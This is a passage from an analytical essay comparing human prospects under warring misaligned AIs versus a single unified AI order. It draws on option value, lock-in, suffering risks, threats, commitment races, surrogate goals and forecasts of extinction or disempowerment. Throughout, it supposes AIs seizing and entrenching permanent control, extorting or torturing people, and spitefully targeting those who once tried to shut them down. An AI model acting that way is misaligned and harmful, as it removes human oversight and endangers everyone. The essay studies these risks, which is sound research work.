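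where E stands for expected value. The first term belongs to someone who finds out the facts and then picks the better option. The second belongs to someone who has to go by the averages. It can't be larger than the first, because a person who knows the facts can always ignore them.

Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) gives a two-period example. A project costs 1 and is equally likely to return 2 or nothing, so starting it today is worth 0 on average. An investor who waits one period learns which return the project will bring and starts it only if the return is 2, which yields a gain of 1 half the time. If a gain next period counts for 90% of a gain today, waiting is worth 0.45, all of which is quasi-option value.

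If the good return is 4 instead of 2, starting today is worth 1 on average and waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 3 = 1.35, so the investor should still wait. But if next period's gains counted for less than two thirds of today's, the investor would lose more from the delay than they gained by learning, and it would be better to start at once.

In finance, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck use "option value" for the net advantage of being able to wait, compared with having to choose now or never. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, treats this net advantage as equivalent to quasi-option value, but Traeger shows that the two can differ. Both are 0.45 in the first version of the example. In the second version, the net advantage is 0.35 and the quasi-option value is still 0.45.

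Neither concept depends on risk aversion, so someone who cares only about expected value should take both seriously. But Fisher points out that the ability to postpone a decision is valuable only if the decision-maker will learn something in the meantime, and that learning is valuable only if they are still free to act on it.

### Two irreversible steps

The same calculation can support living under a unified order first. Suppose the 5% chance of recovery in the conflict lottery is an average over two possibilities. There is a 10% chance that the AIs are so evenly matched, and need people so much, that a war would bring recovery half the time. Otherwise, a war would never bring recovery. In both cases, the risk of extinction is 40%, the risk of something worse is 1%, and the remaining outcomes are bleak survival.

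War is then worth 49.18 if the AIs are evenly matched and 0.18 if they aren't, which averages 5.08 as before. People who could live under the unified order until they learned the truth, and start a war only in the good case, would get

(0.1 × 49.18) + (0.9 × 2) = 6.72.

The quasi-option value is 6.72 − 5.08 = 1.64. Waiting would also cut their overall risk of extinction from 40% to 4%, because in nine cases out of ten they would not start the war.

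Reversibility can also be a reason to prefer the conflict world. Rival AIs can still form a unified order if they reach a settlement or one of them wins. Going back may be impossible, since a singleton in Bostrom's sense can prevent any threat to its supremacy. If so, a conflict world leaves more possibilities open, at least for the people who survive it.

Climate policy has the same structure. Pindyck's *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001) describes two kinds of irreversibility that "work in opposite directions". A society can't recover the money it spends on cutting pollution, which is a reason to wait, and it can't undo much of the damage from pollution, which is a reason to act. In Pindyck's example, a policy costs $2 billion, and a government can adopt it now or decide in ten years, when it will know how harmful the pollution is. Waiting is better by $87 million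 if 2% of the pollutant disappears from the environment each year, but acting now is better by $162 million if only 1% does.

Extinction and a unified order could both be permanent, but which world humanity should prefer can still depend on how permanent each outcome is and on how much harm people suffer while they wait for a reversal.

Extinction looks more clearly irreversible, although another species might rebuild civilisation. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill guesses that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not do so eventually. That might reduce the loss to the universe, but it wouldn't help humans. After a war between AIs, the new species would also probably have to evolve on a planet that an AI already controlled.

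### How an order could become permanent

Much of the research on permanence uses the term "lock-in" to mean the fixing of values, institutions or power for a very long time. MacAskill relies heavily on *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. The paper defines a feature of the world as locked in from a certain time if an observer would be notably uncertain about its long-run form before then and much less uncertain afterwards. The society could keep changing in other ways.

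Their central case is a dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution forever. As MacAskill summarises it, the power trains an AI to understand the constitution and want to enforce it, then gives that AI control over the police and the army. The power stores copies of the AI in several places so that no single disaster can destroy them all. As the working version learns and changes, the power can reload the original to check whether the newer version still has the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

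An AI that ruled for itself could use the same method to preserve its own goals, and would avoid the succession problem Caplan describes. MacAskill adds that a ruler with advanced technology could design its subjects to approve of it, and would then not need to watch them. Upheavals from new inventions would also become rarer as there was less left to invent.

These tools don't all have to exist at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which a government that is secure for ten years uses the time to make itself secure for another twenty, and then for another forty. Suppose the chance of losing power is 10% in the first term and 5% in the second, and halves in each term after that. The government then has about an 81% chance of lasting forever, and nearly nine tenths of its risk of losing power falls in the first three terms, or 70 years. If a unified AI order followed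 this pattern, people would probably have to regain their influence in the first few terms.

Almost nothing that past rulers tried to make permanent has lasted, which is the obvious objection to the idea of lock-in. MacAskill replies that past change doesn't rule out lock-in, since a roulette ball is also unpredictable until it settles. Past rulers died, couldn't choose their successors' values, and couldn't build institutions that would stay faithful to them, and advanced AI might remove all three limits. This is a good answer to the claim that lock-in can't happen, but it gives little idea of how likely lock-in is. MacAskill is not confident that it will happen, and expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by only about a third this century.

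Other writers have doubts about the concept. In his review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson thinks MacAskill's earlier book conflated different ideas under that name. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, lists lock-in among the weakest parts of the argument. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his own main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says that no in-depth technical report supports it, only informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in*, which Riedel later co-wrote, is more thorough, but nobody has observed a society like the one it describes.

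This research may also not apply to a misaligned ruler, because the method depends on making AIs that reliably keep the goals they are given, and a misaligned AI exists only because humans failed to do that. The AI might be much better at it than they were. If it also failed, its successors would have different goals, but those goals might be no better for people. Evidence that AI rule would be unstable is therefore not enough to show that humans would recover, since the order could change completely while they remained powerless.

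### How much chance of escape unity needs

Let q be the chance that people living under the unified order later recover, and suppose that a late recovery is worth as much as an early one. Unity is then worth

2(1 − q) + 100q = 2 + 98q.

This equals the conflict lottery's value of 5.08 when q is about 3.1%. Greaves's imaginary dictatorship has only a 1% chance of being overthrown, and at that chance unity is worth 2.98, less than the conflict lottery.

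But the conflict lottery also ends in bleak survival in 54% of cases, often because the AIs have settled their differences and now rule together. If those survivors have the same chance of escape, q, then conflict is worth 5.08 + 52.92q, and unity is worth the same when q is about 6.8%. The table shows how other assumptions change both figures.

| Assumption | Later recovery possible only under unity | Same chance for bleak survivors of conflict |
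|---|---:|---:|
| Original numbers | 3.1% | 6.8% |
| Bleak survival is worth 5 | 1.8% | 3.9% |
| A late recovery is worth only 50 | 6.4% | 13.9% |
| The unified order has a 25% chance of causing extinction | 4.9% | 17.4% |

The second column of figures is probably the better guide, since an order that emerges from a war isn't necessarily harder to escape than one that formed peacefully. It might be easier to escape if the war had weakened the AIs. But a war could also leave too few people to use a chance to escape.

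If people survived under the order for 1,000 years, a constant yearly chance of recovery of one in 14,000 would be enough to reach 6.8% overall. Someone who rejects unity because it is permanent therefore has to believe that the yearly chance is even lower than that.

Escape velocity could keep q below 6.8%. In the example above, the order has about a 19% chance of ever collapsing, so q reaches 6.8% only if more than a third of the possible collapses would return influence to humans. Some of them would presumably kill everyone or put another AI in charge. If only one in ten returned influence to humans, q would be about 1.9%, and conflict would have the higher expected value under the original numbers.

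### Who would hold the option

The example in which waiting was worth 6.72 assumed that people under the unified order could find out how a war would go and then start one. Both abilities are doubtful. The AI could control what people knew about its rivals, and after a complete merger it would have no rivals. If people learned that a war would help them but couldn't start one, they would still be left with the 2 points of bleak survival.

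Suppose they have some chance of keeping both abilities and otherwise get 2. Staying under the order is then better than an immediate war only if that chance is above about 65%. If the ruler can by definition prevent any internal threat, that chance is close to zero.

Philosophers have had a similar argument about extinction. Bostrom (2013) suggested that, because people are so unsure what is ultimately valuable, keeping the ability to recognise value and steer the future towards it has great option value. Some people take this as a reason to prevent extinction even if the future might be bad, since later generations could correct their course. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* accepts that leaving decisions to wiser successors creates option value, but concludes that it is small, because in most bad futures indifferent or malicious agents are in control, and they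 would make worse decisions than people would today.

Another essay, *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, states the objection in its title. It quotes Lukas Gloor, who thinks people who want to make preventing extinction a top priority give the argument far too much weight. The objection is strongest against a unified AI order, where the indifferent agent is in control by assumption. Bostrom wanted to preserve the ability to steer the future, and people under such an order would have lost it while they were still alive.

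An AI that was unsure whether it would ever need humans would have a reason to delay killing them, because it could still do so later but might be unable to recreate them. This makes human survival under a unified AI order somewhat more likely, though the AI could also store human DNA or digital copies and regard the killing as reversible.

Losing option value doesn't reduce q to zero. The AI might make a disastrous mistake, split into factions or change its mind about people, and none of these would require a human decision. Survival then matters because only living people can benefit from luck. This is a weaker argument for unity than the one about forests, because nobody would choose the right moment to act.

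The case for option value is much stronger before people lose control, while they can still learn and change course. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends ways to keep decisions open during that period, such as treaties that lapse unless governments renew them and a temporary ban on claiming resources in space.

### Whether war would postpone lock-in

A conflict world would preserve more possibilities than a unified order only if the fighting delayed a permanent order and people could use the delay. Suppose that each year a war has a 0.5% chance of ending in recovery, 4% in extinction, 0.1% in something worse, and 5.4% in a unified order that leaves people in bleak survival. The war lasts ten years on average, and its possible outcomes have the same overall probabilities as in the original lottery. In the table, only the speed at which a unified order forms changes.

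| Yearly chance that a unified order forms | Average length of war | Recovery | Extinction | Expected value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10.8% | 6.5 years | 3.2% | 26.0% | 4.00 |
| 5.4% | 10 years | 5.0% | 40.0% | 5.08 |
| 2.7% | 13.7 years | 6.8% | 54.8% | 6.22 |

A longer war gives people more chances to recover but also raises the risk that they die. With these values, the delay is worthwhile if the yearly chance of recovery is above about 0.19%. Below that, people would do better if the AIs settled at once.

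War might also make lock-in happen sooner. MacAskill expects that during explosive technological change, those in power will build surveillance and other defences to protect themselves, at first only temporarily. AIs at war would have an even stronger reason to build them, and the winner could keep them. The war would then have decided which AI imposed the permanent order, which matters to humans only if some of the contenders would treat them better than others.

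Lock-in doesn't require a single winner either. Forethought also considers a world in which defending territory is much easier than taking it. MacAskill thinks this could be true of star systems, and that settling them could begin surprisingly soon. Sending small spacecraft to every star in the Milky Way and to other galaxies might take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total output. If whoever arrived first could hold a system indefinitely, rival AIs might divide the galaxy among themselves and never fight over it again. If humans had won back even one defensible system by then, they could keep it for as long as they liked. Otherwise they would be shut out as permanently as under a single ruler.

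## Outcomes worse than extinction

The illustrative conflict lottery has a 1% chance of ending in a future worse than extinction, valued at −100. Researchers call the danger of such a future a suffering risk, or s-risk, meaning a risk of suffering on a vast scale. Much of the research on how AIs might cause such suffering comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AIs.

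Extinction ends suffering along with everything else, so a future is worse only if it contains enough lives that are worse than no life at all. Biology limits how much people can suffer in total, because there are only about eight billion of them and even the most miserable die within decades. Digital minds would have neither limit, though nobody knows whether they can suffer. A data centre that ran a million of them at a hundred times human speed would produce 100 million years of experience every year, and its owner could use backups to restore any mind that broke down. Someone who is sure that software feels nothing should expect the worst futures to contain much less suffering, though an AI could still keep biological people alive in misery.

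### Threats that an AI has to carry out

*Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Baumann, 2017) treats threats as an important source of suffering risks. An AI that wants something from a rival can threaten to harm whatever the rival cares about. The threat works only if the rival believes it, so the AI may bind itself in advance to carry it out. If the rival then refuses, the AI has to cause the harm, even if it gains nothing from doing so.

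Suppose an AI gains 10 units if a rival gives in to its threat and loses 3 if it has to carry the threat out. On average, the AI gains from making the threat if the rival gives in more than 23% of the time. It could therefore make the threat even if it expected to have to carry it out three times in four. The victims' suffering affects this calculation only because a crueller threat may be more persuasive.

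### Demands that cannot both be met

AIs may also rush to commit themselves. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) compares this to Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash.

Two AIs could each commit to taking 60% of the same resource. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's version of this case, each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in their demands before either learns of the other's. They could try to avoid this by promising to back down if their demands clash. But an AI might keep its demand unconditional because it expects its rival to exploit such a promise by demanding more.

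The AIs don't have to be greedy for this to happen. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs, A and B, each commit to punishing bullies but define bullying differently. A uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. B uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. Suppose they are dividing 100 units of energy and B can use only 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, while the Nash solution gives each AI 50. A therefore demands about 67 and B demands 50, which adds up to about 117, and each believes that the other is a bully.

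Greater intelligence might not stop AIs from making incompatible demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* suggests that there may be no single rational way to bargain, so even extremely capable AIs could start from different assumptions.

When AIs make incompatible demands, the resulting conflict is more likely to kill people than to torture them. It becomes a suffering risk if the AIs have committed to hurting something the other side values, especially if the punishment has no end. Clifton and colleagues describe an "unforgiving" agent that would rather punish its rival indefinitely than accept any settlement except its favourite. They think such an extreme case is unlikely.

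### Cruelty and neglect

Some AIs might want others to suffer. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, defines spite as a preference, at least under some conditions, for frustrating other agents' preferences for its own sake. A spiteful AI would be more willing to fight, and it might also create suffering simply because it valued suffering. Training could favour spite because an AI that likes to retaliate can make believable threats without having to bind itself to carry them out.

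Neglect is less likely to lead to the worst outcomes for biological people, because those who go without food or clean water soon die. Digital workers, however, could go on working in misery for as long as the AI running them had electricity. An AI at war would have reason to run as many of them as its hardware allowed, and checking whether they suffered would use time and computing power that it needed for the war.

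### When an AI's concern puts people in danger

Torturing humans gives an AI leverage only over someone who cares about them. If every AI were indifferent to people, a war might kill everyone, but no AI could win concessions from another by hurting humans. A faction that cared about people might help them recover from the war, but it would also give its rivals a reason to threaten humans.

The faction most likely to bring about recovery could also make the worst futures more likely. Nobody seems to have argued this directly, and it is an inference from two writers who come close. Baumann points out that if an AI infers human preferences and acts on them, other AIs might try to extort resources from it by threatening to violate those preferences, for example by killing people. Kokotajlo warns that if humans built an AI with their own values and it got into fights with other value systems,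 they would wish they had built a "paperclip maximizer", the standard example of an AI with a pointless goal. Neither discusses a war among misaligned AIs.

The danger of extortion depends partly on how much the targeted faction cares about the potential victims. If it would give up only a billionth of its resources to save humanity, a rival could extort no more than that by threatening to kill everyone. A rival that could create trillions of suffering digital people might be able to extort more by threatening to do so.

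It also depends on why the faction helps. An AI that only needs human workers would see a threat to them much like a threat to a power station. Its rival would have a reason to kill or disable the workers but not to torture them. But people would still care about themselves, so if they held the balance of power between two blocs of AIs, either bloc might threaten them to stop them from joining the other.

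Suppose a faction that cares about people exists in a fifth of conflict worlds, and recovery happens only in those worlds. The faction must then succeed a quarter of the time to produce the 5% chance of recovery in the illustrative lottery. Suppose also that threats against people are the only source of futures worth −100, and that those futures replace extinction. Conflict then has a lower expected value than unity if rivals carry out such threats in more than about a fifth of the worlds with a caring faction. So for conflict to be the better choice, the faction has to be at least slightly more likely to rescue people than to get them tortured.

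### How an AI could deflect a threat

An AI that cares about people could try to give its rivals something other than people to threaten. Caspar Oesterheld proposed this idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Baumann named it a "surrogate goal". In Baumann's example, an agent changes its own goals so that it desperately wants to prevent anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. A rival can then threaten to make the sphere instead of killing people. The agent may still give in and lose resources, but if it refuses and the rival carries out the threat, the result is a sphere rather than deaths.

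A safe Pareto improvement is a more general version. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and at least one party better off. It is "safe" if this holds however the parties would have bargained, so they don't have to agree on what would have happened or on what is fair.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates the idea with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or hold back, and by default each commission will use the army. The table shows what each country gets, with the row country's payoff first.

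| | Other country demands | Other country holds back |
|---|---:|---:|
| Demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Holds back | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The two parliaments agree to ban their commissions from using armies. A commission can now make a demand only by sending the country's leader. If both leaders turn up, there is no war and each country gets a payoff of 1, but the parliaments reward the commissions as if the payoff were −3. The commissions therefore face the same choice as before and should make the same decisions. Each parliament's instructions apply only if the other parliament gives the same ones, since otherwise one country could invade while the other could not use its army.

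Suppose each commission makes a demand a quarter of the time, as happens in equilibrium if both randomise in the same way. Under the default arrangement, war breaks out one time in 16 and each country gets 0.75 on average. With the new instructions there is no war, and the average rises to 1. The parliaments don't need to know these probabilities, because every outcome is at least as good for both countries as the one it replaces.

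AIs might do the same by agreeing to honour the result of a simulated war. They could also agree to rule out only the worst weapons. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a case in which two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. They keep these demands but add a clause that applies only if both have adopted it. Under the clause, if the talks fail, each will try to take over without using the device.

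This works only if the AIs can find a less harmful outcome to substitute. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows that payments between the parties make this possible in more situations. In the paper's version of Chicken, each player loses 9 in a crash. By committing to payments and a lottery, the players reduce that loss to 2 without making any other outcome worse for either player. If they can also make insurance-like contracts with an outsider, an improvement exists in almost any game where the total to be shared isn't fixed. Rival AIs that controlled the whole planet might have no outsider to contract with.

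Humans would not be parties to these agreements, so an agreement that benefits every AI might not benefit humans. A surrogate goal would suit supporters of conflict best, because it would protect people from some threats while leaving the rivalry in place. A simulated war would spare people the fighting, but they would then have to live under the winner, without the chance of recovery that a real war might have given them.

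### Would it work?

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tests surrogate goals on language models, using 101 scenarios in which someone threatens a model's user. In one kind of threat, a competitor threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking the user's business. In the surrogate version, the competitor threatens to burn $100 instead. The model should give in to both threats equally often.

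Explaining the idea in the prompt worked poorly, but a three-step method worked much better. The model checks whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat, rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one, and responds to the rewritten version in a fresh session that need not mention surrogate goals. Training the model further worked about equally well but had more side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn without anyone making a threat, the trained models' behaviour changed by about 9%, compared with 1–5% for the three-step method.

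The tests used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are far weaker than current models, and the models could only give in or refuse. The results suggest that an AI can learn to treat two threats alike, but they don't show that a hostile rival AI would believe it had done so. If the rival thinks the surrogate goal is a trick, it will threaten people as before. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that both sides may be unsure exactly how attractive each threat is to the other, which makes it hard to design a surrogate that the rival will prefer. The rival might also threaten both the sphere and the people to make its threat as frightening as possible.

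Making conflict less harmful may encourage AIs to demand more. Suppose one of the two countries gets used to harmless disputes and starts making demands half the time instead of a quarter. If it then meets a neighbour that refuses to give up its army, the chance of war doubles from 6.25% to 12.5%.

For this reason, the Center on Long-Term Risk expects AIs to join such a scheme only if joining doesn't lead their rivals to bargain harder. It is still unclear exactly what the AIs would have to promise. A promise to demand the same share whether or not the rival joins may not be enough. An AI could keep that promise by demanding 60% in both cases, but if it would have demanded only 50% had it known from the start that the rival wouldn't join, the scheme has still made it more aggressive. The AIs might also disagree about which improvement to adopt, which would create another bargaining problem.

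The Center thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without human help, but worries that early decisions could prevent them from doing so. A developer might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone, the AI could never get permission to adopt a surrogate goal.

Surrogate goals would not restrain an AI that wanted people to suffer. They address cruelty that an AI uses as a means to something else, and a spiteful AI would have no reason to target a surrogate, such as a platinum sphere, instead of people.

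### Terrible outcomes under a single ruler

A unified order would remove most reasons for threats, but its ruler might be cruel. An AI that became spiteful in training might stay spiteful after defeating all its rivals. It might single out people who had once tried to shut it down. Macé and colleagues include vengefulness and spite towards particular groups in their definition of spitefulness.

A ruler could also have values that were nearly right. An AI that cared about keeping humans alive, but not about how their lives felt, might refuse to let anyone die. It would be worse if an AI learned in detail what people value and then, because of a design flaw, pursued the opposite. Baumann reports that Robert Miles asked whether any goal would lead to good results if an AI maximised it and avoid bad ones if an AI minimised it. Stuart Armstrong's answer is to pick two excellent futures and give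 one a value of 1, the other −1 and everything else 0. An AI with its goals reversed would then aim for the second future.

A surrogate goal might help in the same way. If an AI considered a platinum sphere the worst possible outcome, reversing its goals would lead it to produce spheres instead of torture. Yudkowsky considered a similar safeguard and concluded that it fails because the AI would have reasons to change its goals again. For instance, it might want to replace the sphere with another surrogate. Baumann thinks a commitment against further changes might solve this.

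These errors are possible only because the AI has learned some of what humans care about. An AI with no interest in people would have no reason to keep them alive in misery. Greenblatt estimates an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a weak reason to keep people alive, but this is not entirely reassuring, because some of those reasons could lead to lives that nobody would want.

The ruler might also exploit digital workers without wanting to hurt them. If suffering made them less productive, the ruler would probably redesign them. If fear or pain made them work harder, the ruler would have a reason to preserve those feelings, and there would be no court, competitor or rebellion to stop it. The number of victims could be enormous because the order might last so long. A regime that lasted a billion years and had a thousandth as many victims at any one time as a ten-year war would cause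 100,000 times as much suffering, if each victim suffered equally.

A war that ended in a unified order could also lead to any of these outcomes, so the dangers of AI rule count against both options.

### How much the worst futures matter

Suppose the chance of a future worth −100 under conflict rises from 1%, and the chance of extinction falls by the same amount. Each added percentage point lowers the expected value of conflict by 1. Conflict's expected value starts 3.08 above unity's, so unity overtakes it when the chance of the −100 future reaches about 4.1%. If that chance stays at 1%, unity overtakes conflict when the worst future is worth less than about −408. Risk-averse people would switch to unity before these thresholds.

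Both figures assume that unity can't lead to such a future. The table shows what happens if it can, with the added risk taken from the probability of bleak survival.

| Value of the worst future | Chance under conflict at which unity becomes better, if unity has no such risk | Same, if unity has a 1% risk |
|---:|---:|---:|
| −100 | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| −408 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| −1,000 | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| −10,000 | 0.04% | 1.04% |

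As the worst future gets worse, the chance of recovery matters less. If the worst future is assigned a value of −10,000, the better option is almost always the one with the smaller chance of vast suffering, which could be either conflict or unity.

People disagree widely about how to value the worst future. One way to find out what someone believes is to ask what chance of recovery they would need to choose a gamble between recovery and the worst future over certain extinction. If extinction is valued at 0 and recovery at 100, someone who needs at least a 50% chance of recovery values the worst future at −100. A minimum of 80% implies a value of −400, and 91% implies about −1,000.

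Pettigrew's model treats the best and worst futures as equally far from zero. Supporters of this symmetry can argue that humans feel pain more intensely than pleasure only because of how they evolved, since a fatal injury did an animal more harm than any single meal could do it good. Digital minds might be capable of joy as intense as any agony. There might also be many more happy digital minds than suffering ones, because many agents want to create happiness and few want to create suffering.

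People with suffering-focused views reply that preventing extreme suffering is more urgent than creating happiness, however intense. Many people would refuse a day of the worst torture in return for a day of the greatest bliss. Some would refuse it even for a year of bliss, which implies that they give a day of such suffering more than 365 times the weight of a day of bliss. On the strictest version of these views, no amount of happiness can make up for such suffering, so the 5% chance of recovery would matter only if the two worlds carried exactly the same risk of the worst outcome.

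## Whether the probabilities can be estimated

All the lotteries so far have used invented odds. With the original values, conflict has the higher expected value only if it gives humans more than about a 1.9% chance of recovery, so someone choosing between the two worlds needs to know whether the real chance is above that threshold. Nobody has seen a war between powerful AI systems, so any estimate has to come from people's judgement, comparisons with other events, or a model.

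### What people have forecast

In February 2026, 59 people attending a private meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk published their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. Most of them had already decided that such risks deserved their attention, so a wider group would probably give lower estimates.

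Even accurate answers would not help here, because the question combines extinction and disempowerment, and this choice requires a separate probability for each. Someone who answers 25% might expect a 5% chance of extinction and a 20% chance of disempowerment, or the reverse. Recovery after a loss of control would fall in the remaining 75%, along with every future in which humans never lost control. The organisers also didn't ask whether the AIs would be united or fighting each other.

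A few other forecasts come closer. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked 75 researchers in August 2020 to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability that each scenario was the cause. One scenario involved a single hostile AI, and another involved several AIs that seek influence. The median estimate for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, but every scenario received an estimate of 70% or more from at least one researcher. The researchers' median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The survey included a war scenario, but the war was between humans. Because the researchers had to assume a catastrophe, their answers don't cover recovery.

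Users of the forecasting website Metaculus have estimated the chance of a singleton directly. Their forecast on *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) was 50% in October 2024, with a spread from 17% to 74%. By November 2025 it had fallen to 33%. A shift that large among fewer than 60 forecasters suggests that they had little firm evidence. The question also covers singletons that serve humans well, and a world without a singleton would not necessarily be at war.

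Estimates based on deaths are no better. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts and members of the public considered the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. That definition excludes a takeover that killed few people and left the rest powerless forever.

In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt separates extinction from disempowerment. He calls the notes low-effort and thinks that, on typical views, the difference between a 10% and a 90% chance that a takeover causes extinction shouldn't much change what people do. That is reasonable for someone trying to prevent a takeover, which would be terrible either way, but the difference could decide the choice between conflict and unity. If bleak survival is worth 20 and extinction 0, a unified order with a 10% chance of extinction is worth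 18, and one with a 90% chance is worth 2. The illustrative conflict lottery, at 14.8, is worse than the first and better than the second.

Nobody seems to have published a forecast of the most important probability, the chance that humans would regain influence during a war among misaligned AIs.

### Are such forecasts worth anything?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic, and that all three fail for existential risk from AI. This would help explain why the forecasts disagree.

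Forecasters can generalise from similar events, as insurers do when they estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. But human extinction caused by AI has no close precedent, and forecasters can learn little from extinct animals or the industrial revolution about whether people will lose control of a superintelligence. Forecasters can also reason from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from giant asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects them to large ones. No comparable theory exists for AI. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, which they might defend by pointing to a good record of past forecasts.

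Estimates vary widely. In a 2022 tournament where forecasters tried to persuade one another, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on other questions, gave 0.38%. Past records can't settle who is right, partly because errors about rare events barely affect a forecaster's score under the usual methods. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better.

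A 5% chance of recovery is large enough to avoid that problem. After 200 similar wars, it would be fairly easy to tell a 5% chance, which would produce about ten recoveries, from a 1% chance, which would produce about two, but there have been no such wars.

Later results from the tournament do little to show which group's forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on a test of mathematical problems, experts had given the actual result a 21.4% chance and superforecasters 9.3%. This is a reason to take the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk less seriously, but a forecaster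 who is right about how fast AI will improve could still be wrong about how several AIs would treat people.

In *AI Reference Classes* (2023), Zachary Freitas Groff compares AI takeover with several sets of past events. He finds that the expected share of the world that AI will control is much larger than the chance of human extinction, which would make bleak survival more likely than many people assume. He calls the exercise rough, and it depends on subjective decisions about which events are similar. Narayanan and Kapoor object to this kind of subjectivity.

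The best reply to them is that people often have to choose before good numbers exist. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. When doing nothing also carries risks, people have to work with rough and contested estimates. Someone who refuses to use any probability for recovery still ends up in one world or the other, and may have relied on an unstated guess to get there.

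*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* similarly argues that not knowing how large a danger is is no reason to dismiss it. This makes sense as advice about building dangerous AI, because going more slowly is cautious. It is less useful for comparing conflict with unity. Conflict may kill everyone and a unified AI order may remove human influence forever, so people who disagree about which loss is worse will also disagree about which choice is cautious.

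Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also partly about legitimacy. They don't object to forecasting for research or private decisions. But a government that imposes heavy burdens on people owes them an explanation, and "an expert guessed 5%" is a poor one. A good explanation seems even more important if the policy is to provoke a war that might kill everybody. People can't avoid judging the odds, as the reply shows, but that doesn't mean they should settle on a single number and act as if they knew it.

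### Known odds and unknown odds

Decision theorists often use "risk" for cases where people know the probabilities, as with a fair die, and "uncertainty" for cases where they don't. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, describes a die that combines the two. You have seen three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank, and you know nothing about the other three. The chance of rolling a star could be anything from 1/6, if the hidden faces are all blank, to 4/6, if they all have stars. You might say 1/3, because one in three of the faces you have seen has a star, but that figure doesn't reflect how little you know about the hidden faces.

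Lohn calls the 1/6 "Belief", meaning the strength of the evidence for a star, and the 4/6 "Plausibility", meaning what remains after subtracting the evidence against a star from 1. An expert's opinion divides in the same way into evidence for, evidence against and ignorance. The probability is then the evidence for, divided by the total evidence for and against. An expert who gives humans a 5% chance of recovery might have 5% for, 95% against and no ignorance. Another might have 0.05% for, 0.95% against and 99% ignorance. Both would say "5%", although the second has almost no evidence either way.

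Separating ignorance from evidence makes a difference when somebody combines several opinions. In one of Lohn's examples, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain that a catastrophe will happen. If the rest of each opinion is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, it is only 3% or 4%, depending on the method. Lohn admits that the disagreement between methods is a serious shortcoming. The separation makes it clearer what an expert means, but the numbers are still guesses.

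Modest disagreements about the parts of a model can produce enormous disagreements about its result. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four layers of protection against AI. Technical barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humans might ban the research. If both fail, the AIs' goals might lead them to spare humanity, or people might detect and disable the dangerous ones. Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail, so the chance of destruction is the product of each layer's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed.

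If every layer has a 90% chance of working, the chance of destruction is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. If every layer has a 10% chance, it is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Someone who puts each layer between 5% and 25% gets a range from about 32% to 81%. (The paper gives 24% for the lower end, but 0.75⁴ is about 32%.)

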